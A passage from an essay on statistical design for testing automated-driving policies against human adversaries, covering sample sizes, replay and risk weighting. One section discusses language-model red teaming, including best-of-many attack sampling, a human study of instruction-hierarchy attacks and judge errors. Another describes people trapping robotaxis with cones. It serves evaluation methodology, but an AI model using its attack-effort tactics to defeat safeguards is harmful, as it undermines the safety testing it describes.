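| uᵢ, participant | varies, average 0 | If hers is +1, her odds of causing a failure are 2.7 times the average participant's, with either policy |

For an average participant, B starts out safer, with a failure rate of 1.5%. By the fifteenth encounter, both policies have a failure rate of 10.9%. By the twentieth, B is worse, at 20.6% compared with 16.8% for A. Over all 20 encounters, the average failure rates are 8.2% for A and 7.7% for B, so a tester who compared only these averages would conclude that the policies were about equally good.

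The policy term compares the policies at the first encounter, before anyone could adapt. With random assignment, it is the fairest comparison in the model. The interaction term shows whether people learn faster against one of the policies, but it doesn't remove the confounding.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a simpler model of this kind to their merging experiment, with a separate starting level for each pair of drivers. These levels varied so much that, when neither car had an advantage at the start, the model estimated that the left-hand driver would go first in 24% of trials for one pair and 54% for another. Two testers who each recruited one of those pairs would have reached different conclusions about the same road.

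The model used by Chen and colleagues includes a term for whether a drive came first, second, third or fourth, but no interaction between that term and truck share. It therefore assumes that people change over the session in the same way in every condition. In an adversarial test, that assumption would ignore the main problem, which is that people may change differently from one condition to another. A within-person test of two policies also needs a term for which policy came first, and possibly one that lets people learn at different speeds.

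A dozen collisions aren't enough to estimate all these terms, so the model suits adversarial sessions with frequent failures, or common outcomes such as hard braking. The encounter number also combines two kinds of learning, because a participant may be discovering the policy's weakness or getting better with the steering wheel. A few encounters with a scripted car at the start and end of the session would help separate them, since improvement against the scripted car can't come from knowing the policy.

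### The Delft collisions, counted again

The Delft merging experiment shows that a handful of collisions is weak evidence. Scarì and colleagues report that three of 400 trials between people ended in a collision (0.75%), compared with 11 of 400 with the automated car (2.75%). They found no significant difference but don't name the test they used.

Fisher's exact test suits such small numbers. It takes the 14 collisions as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as 3 to 11 between two sets of 400 trials. The chance of three or fewer in the first set is

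Σ C(400, x) · C(400, 14 − x) / C(800, 14), for x from 0 to 3, which is 0.028

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. Doubling the result to include an equally uneven split the other way gives p = 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A reader might well suspect from these figures that the automated car really was more dangerous.

However, the 400 human trials are probably only 200 separate drives. When two participants met, one was on the motorway and the other on the slip road. The paper labels trials by the driver of interest, so the same drive counts once as "highway with human" and once as "on-ramp with human". This is consistent with the number of participants, since ten pairs with 20 drives each make 200 drives. The 400 trials with the automated car were all separate, because each of the 20 participants had 20 encounters with it.

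The collisions don't seem to be counted twice, because one human condition has two and the other has one, and double counting would make them equal. The fairer comparison is therefore three collisions in 200 drives (1.5%) for the human conditions and 11 in 400 (2.75%) for the automated car. Fisher's test then gives p ≈ 0.4, which is no real evidence of a difference. It doesn't show that the two are equally safe either, since an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 percentage points in the automated car's favour to 3.6 points against it.

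Even these tests treat every drive as independent, although only 20 people produced them all. The opponents also differed between the two sets, because people who had noticed something odd about the green and grey cars drove differently around them.

The human baseline also depends heavily on the set-up. In the earlier Delft experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, the cars would collide in every trial unless someone reacted, and pairs of people collided in 2.8% of trials. That is almost exactly the automated car's rate in the later study. Because of the earlier experiment's design, the human rates from the two studies aren't comparable, and neither would be a fair baseline for a policy tested on a different road.

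### How many encounters would be enough

Suppose the true failure rates of two policies were the ones first reported, 0.75% and 2.75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, a tester needs this many independent encounters with each policy:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.0342 / 0.0004 ≈ 670

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80%. With the corrected rates of 1.5% and 2.75%, the answer is about 2,080, because the difference is smaller.

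Encounters with the same person are not independent, however. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from stable differences between people. Medical researchers have the same problem when they randomise whole clinics instead of patients, and they multiply the sample by a design effect. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula, in which m is the number of patients per clinic, or here encounters per participant:

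design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

If each person has 20 encounters and the ICC is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. In a between-person design, the tester therefore needs about 1,300 encounters with each policy, or 65 people per policy. With the corrected Delft rates, she would need about 4,060 encounters with each policy, or just over 200 people per policy.

Longer sessions don't help much. If each person drives 40 encounters, she still needs about 50 people per policy, and they would drive nearly 2,000 encounters between them. At an ICC of 0.05, she needs at least about 34 people per policy, however long the sessions are.

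A within-person design needs far fewer people. If people differ only in general skill, their differences cancel and the tester needs about 640 encounters with each policy. That takes 32 people in total, each meeting each policy 20 times, instead of 130 people. The saving is smaller if some people are especially good against A and others against B, and the calculation assumes that nobody uses an exploit learned against one policy on the other.

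When failures are rare, even an ICC of 0.05 means that failure rates differ a great deal between people. With an average failure rate of 2.75%, this ICC implies a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points between personal failure rates. Most participants would almost never cause a failure, and a few would cause many.

Other studies report higher values for other kinds of outcome. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), stable differences between human attackers accounted for 25.5% of the variance in how often they used each technique. If that figure applied to driving failures, the design effect would be 5.8 and the number of encounters would rise from 670 to about 3,900. The figure probably doesn't carry over directly, because a driving failure is a rare yes-or-no outcome rather than a count, but it suggests that 0.05 could be too low for adversaries.

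It is also easy to take the wrong ICC from a mixed model, because some statistics packages report it for an unobserved scale behind the yes-or-no outcome. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against using that ICC directly in the design effect. If the participant term has a standard deviation of 1, the ICC on the unobserved scale is 1/(1 + π²/3), or 0.23. For failures that occur in about 2% of encounters, the ICC of the actual outcomes is only about 0.03. Using 0.23 instead would more than triple the calculated sample size.

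All these formulas are approximations, and they are less accurate for rare outcomes and small groups. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests that simulation may be a better way to choose the sample size in such cases. The tester would invent participants with different failure rates, generate a few thousand simulated experiments, and count how many detect the difference.

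### What happens when collisions are left out

Siebinga and colleagues, like Scarì and colleagues, left collisions out of their main analysis, because they were modelling who went first, which is unclear after a crash. But excluding trials because of how they ended can distort a comparison between policies, since the policies affect which trials are excluded.

In the experiment by Scarì and colleagues, at most 3% of the trials in any condition are missing, so a simple percentage, such as the share of merges after which people felt unsafe, can be wrong by at most about three percentage points. Missing trials can distort measures of the worst encounters much more. If a tester removes 3% of the trials because they ended in a collision and then compares the smallest 5% of gaps, she has lost more than half of the encounters she wanted to measure.

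The missing trials are also unevenly spread across conditions. In the experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, five of the 28 collisions came from the starting condition in which neither driver had an advantage, while some other conditions had only one. Excluding collisions therefore removed the most trials from the condition that required the most negotiation between drivers.

Leaving out encounters that end in a collision can reverse the ranking of two policies in an adversarial test. Suppose each policy gets into 20 dangerous situations in 100 encounters. Policy A collides in ten of them and brakes hard in the other ten, while policy B collides in two and brakes hard in 18. Without the encounters that ended in a collision, A braked hard in 10 of 90 (11%) and B in 18 of 98 (18%). B looks like the more erratic driver because it braked hard in eight more dangerous situations instead of colliding.

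The simplest solution is to keep every encounter and rank the outcomes from worst to best, as a collision, a near miss or an uneventful merge. If a measure makes no sense after a collision, the tester can report it for only the encounters without one, along with the number of collisions.

### Equal effort and equal criteria

People who test language models have run into the same difficulties. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model break its rules, and testers usually report an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such rates can be compared only if they represent the same kind of quantity and the measurements are accurate enough for each system. Their example of breaking the first condition is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under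 the old one.

One of their examples concerns two attack methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first, the original researchers took 392 answers to each request and picked the one that looked most successful. The second method got one answer per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The equivalent mistake with driving policies would be to give policy A's opponents an afternoon and policy B's opponents one attempt, then count how many in each group caused a failure.

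A program can be limited to a fixed number of attempts, but people decide for themselves how hard to try. OpenAI researchers measured this in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). They had 127 people try to make three systems violate instructions that should take priority: a language model, a version of it retrained to resist such attacks, and the retrained version with a second check on its answers. The attackers could revise their attempts as often as they liked.

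| System | Tasks with a successful attack | Average attempts per task | Successes per attempt, as reported | First column divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2% | 32.8 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Retrained model | 11.7% | 52.4 | 0.4% | 0.22% |
| Retrained model with check | 7.1% | 43.1 | 0.2% | 0.16% |

The retrained model is clearly better than the original, because people tried more often and still succeeded less. The benefit of the extra check is less certain, because the success rate fell by 39% but people also made 18% fewer attempts. The improvement is about 26% based on the last column, but 50% based on the reported rates per attempt. Those reported rates are heavily rounded, and they may be averages of each task's own rate, which would give quick successes more weight. Reporting the number of attempts is useful, but dividing by it doesn't fully correct for unequal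 effort, because it partly depends on how strong the system is. People may stop once they succeed or give up when nothing works.

Guo and colleagues designed the pay to keep people trying. For each system and task, the bounty grew by $30 for every person assigned, and those who succeeded split it. With 17 people, the bounty was $510, so six winners would get $85 each and a single winner would get it all. The total reward was the same for a strong system as for a weak one, whereas a fixed payment per success would have made the strong system less worthwhile to attack. People also lost money by sharing a trick, because each additional winner reduced their share. A driving test could use the same scheme, splitting the bounty among everyone who causes an avoidable failure within a fixed number of encounters.

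The second condition, accurate measurement, can fail even if the same judge scores every system. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half of the time, and the judge is right in 80% of cases for each. But the judge tends to miss failures in one system and to report false ones in the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. *AI Security Leaderboard* checked its automatic judge against people, separately for each model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 21 of 85 real successes. For the other two models, the human-checked answers contained no real successes, so the judge's miss rate could not be estimated.

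A driving simulator detects collisions reliably, but deciding whether one was avoidable takes judgement. If that judgement relies on a reference driver that can only brake, it may be less accurate for a policy that often swerves than for one that stays in its lane. The tester should have people review a sample of encounters with each policy, without knowing which policy was driving, and should report the errors for each policy separately. A policy that seldom fails produces few failures to review, so the sample has to include encounters scored as harmless.

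### Replay, models and fresh participants

Replaying participants' recorded actions seems to solve the problem of unequal opponents. A set of recordings, such as the scenario files that Bi and Wang's simulator exports, makes a good regression test, which checks after every software change that old failures haven't come back.

The recording is a fair test only until the new policy does something different from the old one. After that, the new policy may pass despite still having the weakness, as in the earlier merge example, or fail despite being better. Suppose the old policy ignored a pedestrian at the kerb and kept going at 15 m/s, while the participant followed 12 m behind at the same speed. If the new policy brakes at 3 m/s², the recorded car drives into it 2.8 seconds later, although a real driver would almost certainly have slowed down.

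*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly replay can fail in 2,636 recorded traffic scenes. The automated car took a different path from the one it had originally driven, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. At least one of them collided with the automated car in 83% of the scenes. The researchers chose paths that required the other road users to react, so the figure would be much lower for small changes to a policy. A tester can limit the problem by recording when the new policy first strays from the old path, say by half a metre, and discarding the result if this happens well before the critical moment. A live participant could then take over from that point.

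A model trained on the participants' recordings can react, and if its weights are frozen, every policy faces the same opponent. Learned traffic is already replacing rule-based traffic in benchmarks such as *nuPlan-R* (2025). In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the other road users caused an average of 0.98 collisions per scene with the automated car when they followed their recordings, and 0.14 when the best learned models controlled them. When those models also controlled the automated car, the average was about 0.01. The difference between 0.14 and 0.01 is partly due to the awkward paths the researchers had chosen for the car, but the models also responded less well to a car they weren't controlling.

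The most realistic models did not always react best. One model caused about a quarter as many collisions with the automated car as another that matched recorded traffic more closely. A tester who wants a model of her participants should therefore check whether it responds to surprises as they did, as well as how closely it follows their usual paths.

The training data can also bias the comparison. If all the recordings come from encounters with policy A, the model learns tricks that work on A. Policy B will then look safer, for the same reason as in the example at the start. The model needs equal amounts of data from encounters with each policy, and even then it is unlikely to produce a trick that no participant used.

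| Opponent | Same for both policies? | Reacts to a changed policy? | Finds new exploits? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed actions | Yes, until the policy departs from the recording | No | No | Checking for the return of known failures |
| Learned model of participants | Yes, if frozen | Yes, much as people did in the recordings | Rarely | Comparing many versions cheaply |
| Fresh participants | No | Yes | Yes | Final comparison of a few versions |

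Results from a fixed set of attacks can greatly overstate how well a system will do against people who adapt. The retrained language model in the OpenAI study resisted every attack in one stored set, while the original resisted 44%. But people who could revise their attacks beat the retrained model on 11.7% of tasks. The stored attacks involved a different kind of task, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

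The main comparison needs new participants for each version of the policy, because people who have tested an earlier version bring what they learned to the next one. If they had to discover a feint while testing version 1, they can use it on version 2 from the start, which makes version 2 look worse. Experienced participants are still useful in a separate session, where they can try to adapt the old feint to the new version, which a replay can't do.

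## What the results say about real roads

Tests with new participants can show which of two policies lasts longer against people trying to make it fail, but the failure rates don't measure how often either policy would crash on real roads. Participants choose the situations they think are most likely to defeat the car, and those situations might come up every day in ordinary driving or almost never.

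### Weighting failures by how often they come up

Let fₖ be the number of encounters of kind k per million kilometres of driving, and pₖ the chance that the policy fails in one of them. The expected number of failures per million kilometres is

R = Σ fₖ × pₖ

In this invented case, the policy's most obvious weakness isn't its largest source of failures:

| Kind of encounter | Occurrences per million km | Failure rate | Failures per million km |
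|---|---|---|---|
| Feint | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Ordinary cut-in | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A session with equal numbers of feints and cut-ins would give a failure rate of about 15%. On real roads, the policy would fail in 0.13% of these encounters, because nearly all of them are ordinary cut-ins. Eliminating failures in feints would prevent three failures per million kilometres, whereas halving the failure rate in cut-ins would prevent five.

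The formula counts every failure equally, regardless of how much harm it does. If a failure in a feint did four times as much harm on average as one in a cut-in, feints would cause slightly more harm overall (12 units compared with 10). The 30% may also be too high for real roads, because it comes from people who have practised on this policy.

A session can't measure fₖ, since the instructions and the pay largely determine how often participants feint. The tester has to take fₖ from recordings of real traffic, and the real rate can change after the recordings end. If drivers learned about the feint and used it 33 times per million kilometres instead of 10, it would cause as many failures as the cut-ins.

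The policy's driving style can also change how often other drivers do something, such as cut in. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes 120 runs in which Autoware followed a car that pulled away, cruised and then made an emergency stop. Autoware never hit the car, but its median headway, the time gap to the car in front, was 8.5 seconds. The top of the assessment's normal range is 2.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, an 8.5-second headway is a gap of 118 m, which presumably makes other drivers more likely to cut in. A policy can therefore pass a car-following test by driving in a way that exposes it to more cut-ins.

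### When an exploit gets out

Robotaxis show how people use an exploit once they know about it. In the summer of 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a TikTok video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a driverless car (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The car's software treats the cone as a construction hazard it can't pass, according to Cuthbertson in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*.

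Cones still worked against self-driving cars in 2026. Waymo started its Denver service that September, and by late November it had recorded about 30 incidents in which someone trapped one of its cars and threw eggs at it. Waymo believes the same man was responsible each time. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, he stops his own car in front of the Waymo, takes cones from the boot and places them around the Waymo. He may not have got the idea from the video, since people in Phoenix had used similar tactics in 2021. Prosecutors in Denver decided not to file criminal charges, so there is little to discourage imitators.

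One person can noticeably raise the frequency of an encounter in one city. Waymo has more than 100 cars in Denver. If 100 of them each drove 200 km a day for 80 days (both assumed figures), the man trapped a car almost 20 times per million kilometres, about twice the rate of the feint in the invented case. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week. Over the whole fleet's driving in those 80 days, the same 30 incidents come to about 0.4 per million kilometres. An accurate fleet-wide estimate of fₖ can therefore be far too low for one city.

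Some people interfere with self-driving cars without any equipment. Griffith reported in The New York Times in March 2026 that a man in San Francisco had attacked a Waymo with three passengers inside. The car didn't move while he stood close to it, and Waymo's support staff told the passengers that they would not manually direct it away. The attack lasted about six minutes. Waymo called such events rare. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, then tries again. The Cybercab stopped each time, but a Jeep got stuck behind it and had to change lanes.

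The car hit no one in any of these cases, so it would pass a test that counts only avoidable collisions. To detect this kind of weakness, a tester would have to measure how long a participant can hold the car in place and check whether the car finds a safe way out when one exists.

These cases are weaker evidence that a feint like the one in the merge example would spread. Someone who blocks a robotaxi loses almost nothing, whereas a driver who tricks one into a collision damages her own car and may get hurt. The exploits most likely to spread among ordinary drivers are probably those that save time at no risk, such as edging into a junction because the automated car always waits.

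### Whether drivers take advantage of cautious cars

The simulator study from Pittsburgh and Chalmers found that people were more likely to exploit conservative cars, but the evidence from real roads is mixed. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's public recordings to compare 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of a Waymo and 9.57 m in front of a human driver. The difference was almost as large among cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h (7.51 m and 9.25 m).

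The details fit deliberate exploitation less well. Gaps under 10 m were more common in front of the Waymo (68% compared with 52%), but gaps under 5 m were rarer (9% compared with 14%). Drivers counting on the Waymo to brake would presumably have left more of the tightest gaps. By the paper's definitions, the Waymo was closing on the other car in only 61 of the 706 cases. In the rest, the car cutting in was at least as fast, so the gap was not shrinking at that moment. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the higher speed of these cars as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to accommodate them, but a faster car in front pulls away, so the Waymo has less to accommodate.

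Two of the paper's measurements also conflict. The paper defines the minimum distance as the smallest separation during the whole lane change, so it can't exceed the gap at entry. But for the Waymo cases, the median minimum distance is 12.1 m, while the median entry gap is only 7.58 m. At least one of the two measures must differ from its description.

Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe what drivers intended, and that the gaps might be smaller because the Waymo tends to leave more room in front. According to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), the recordings also mostly reflect driving policies from before 2021, when few people had much experience driving near a Waymo.

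Two smaller studies give some idea of how experience with automated cars might change drivers' behavior. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, a Dutch field test, 18 people drove in a controlled area and met an ordinary car and one that only appeared to be automated. The smallest gap they would accept, called the critical gap, was significantly smaller in front of the supposedly automated car. The researchers also gave participants positive or negative information about automated cars' behavior, which can itself change the gaps people accept. In a British pilot study, TRL's *GATEway Project*, a few participants felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated car, but most decided by the size of the gap and whether it seemed safe. TRL suggests that drivers didn't yet know enough about automated cars to treat them differently, and that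 some might adapt as the cars become more common.

Drivers probably accept somewhat smaller gaps in front of automated cars, but none of these studies shows that they do it to exploit the cars.

### The same crossing on a street and in a headset

Even if a tester knows how often an encounter occurs on the road, people may behave differently in simulation. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, tested this with 18 people at a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain. The participants crossed in front of a real automated car and in a full-scale copy of the scene in CARLA, which they saw through a headset while walking. In both versions, the car approached at 30 km/h and always stopped, braking either gently (0.9 m/s²) or harder (1.8 m/s²). In some crossings, a light on the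 front of the car changed from red to green to show that the car had noticed the pedestrian. Each person experienced all four combinations of braking and light in random order.

The researchers measured how far away the car was when each person decided to cross. Without the light, the car was significantly further away when people decided on the real street than in the headset (p was about 0.002 with gentle braking and 0.007 with harder braking). With the light, the distances did not differ significantly. In all four conditions, people looked at the virtual car for longer than the real one. With gentle braking and the light on, in the four seconds around their decision, they took an average of 3.3 strides on the street and 2.5 in the headset.

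People were therefore more cautious in virtual reality, at least when the car gave no signal. This may be because the headset showed only 15 to 20 images a second, which could have made it harder to see the car slowing down. Half of the participants had also never used a headset before. The researchers combined four measures into an overall test of caution and reported 99.9% certainty for gentle braking without the light. That figure is probably too high, because their method assumes that the measures are independent, and someone who waits longer before crossing will also let the car come closer.

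Some comparisons between conditions also came out differently in the headset than on the street, which matters more for comparing two policies than a constant difference in caution would. On the street, people decided earlier when the car braked gently without the light than when it braked hard with the light, but in the headset this difference was not significant. With harder braking, the light made people decide significantly earlier only in the headset. A tester who used the headset to compare a policy that brakes early with one that relies on a light could overrate the light.

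The real crossing wasn't very dangerous either, since a backup driver sat at the wheel and a supervisor in the back could trigger an emergency stop. So the experiment doesn't show which risks people would take in a simulator but be afraid to take in traffic. Tran and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggest the opposite bias, in which people took more risks when they couldn't get hurt and started to cross with less time before the car would reach them. The participants in *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a virtual-reality study of pedestrians, differed too much for a single correction to be right for all of them. Most said they crossed much as they usually would, but some took more risks because the cars were virtual, for example by crossing without looking, and one became more careful after a virtual crash.

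In the risk formula, the absence of danger mainly inflates fₖ, but it can also raise pₖ if a participant holds her course longer before giving way. Unusual controls mostly affect pₖ, and can raise or lower it. A driver without mirrors might cut in too close by accident, or bungle a feint she could manage in her own car.

Using mostly students as participants affects which encounters occur in the test. Twenty people in their early twenties may never cross the road slowly and with pauses, as an 80-year-old might. Recruiting more students would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't add the missing encounters. The Alcalá group was more varied than most, with ages from 24 to 62, but it included no children or elderly people, and 39% of its members already knew a lot about automated vehicles.

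### Which claims a result can support

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can fail in this way | One avoidable failure that recurs when the tester replays it | The failure depends on the simulator and disappears on a track |
| Policy B is more robust than policy A against this kind of opponent | Fresh participants for each policy, with the same starts, instructions and scoring | The simulator changes people's behaviour in a way that favours one policy |
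| The policy fails x times per million km | Failure rates for all the important kinds of encounter, and road data on how often each occurs | An important kind is missing, or its frequency changes |

The claim that a failure exists is the easiest of these to defend. If a real car could make the same movements as the participant, it hardly matters that she made them for a €5 bonus and at no risk to herself. Testers can then use a soft target on a track to check whether the failure also occurs with real sensors and brakes.

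Comparisons of robustness between policies depend more on the participants and apply only to people like them. A policy that takes longer to fail than another against gamers with an hour to spare may do no better against commuters, who don't look for weaknesses but may have habits that the policy handles badly.

An interactive test can't by itself show that a policy's risk on the road is low, even if nobody makes the policy fail. If no failures occur in n independent encounters, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 cut-ins without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be 1%. At 10,000 cut-ins per million kilometres, a 1% rate would mean 100 failures, ten times as many as in the invented case. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cut-ins without a failure, and they would have to resemble those on real roads. For Autoware's 120 car-following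 runs, the limit is 2.5% per run.

A car can also have a low risk of crashing on real roads and still be easy to exploit. Griffith notes that, in Waymo's own data, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have over the same distance. That figure comes from counting crashes over many millions of kilometres, and no interactive test could replace that count. But the count doesn't measure how easily a hostile pedestrian can trap the car's passengers.

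### What carmakers and regulators use

Human opponents seem to play little part in industrial testing so far, although the best available evidence covers only one company. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 21 practitioners at a large carmaker. A few of them first listed and rated the company's open questions about testing. The two highest-rated, at 4.4 out of 5, were how to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that such testing is complete. The question of whether a simulation is credible scored 4.2.

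The researchers then selected 17 papers on the top two questions and asked the practitioners whether the methods would be useful. Sixteen papers describe ways to generate difficult scenarios automatically, and the other uses recorded driving to improve coverage. As Song and colleagues describe them, none of the methods puts a person in control of another road user. The search included no terms for human participants, so it may have missed relevant work.

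Several of the practitioners' comments also apply to interactive human tests. They particularly liked a method that computes the hardest situations a vehicle can still handle, which is close to the idea of counting only avoidable collisions. They questioned methods that produce rule violations without plausible behaviour. Using a human opponent should partly address that objection. The company was moving from static scenarios to reactive ones, but many of its stored scenarios were recordings that engineers couldn't freely change. The practitioners thought a simulated pedestrian trained to cause collisions could be useful, but they weren't using one.

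They also considered deadlocks, in which vehicles wait for each other indefinitely, less critical than collisions and not a current priority. That is reasonable for a car with a driver who can sort out the situation, but harder to justify for a robotaxi, whose passengers can't drive it away from someone hitting the windows.

The reference driver in the UN regulation can help to decide whether a collision with a participant was avoidable, but that doesn't mean an authority will accept the session as evidence for approval. Approval can also depend on matters unrelated to interaction. Carscoops reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation in September 2026 into how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. The Cybercab could meet every equipment standard and still have a driving policy that other road users can easily exploit.

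A developer who wants to submit results from tests with human opponents should ask the authority beforehand whether it will consider them and what records it would need. The results are easier to use within a company, because engineers can add recorded failures to their existing set of scenarios.
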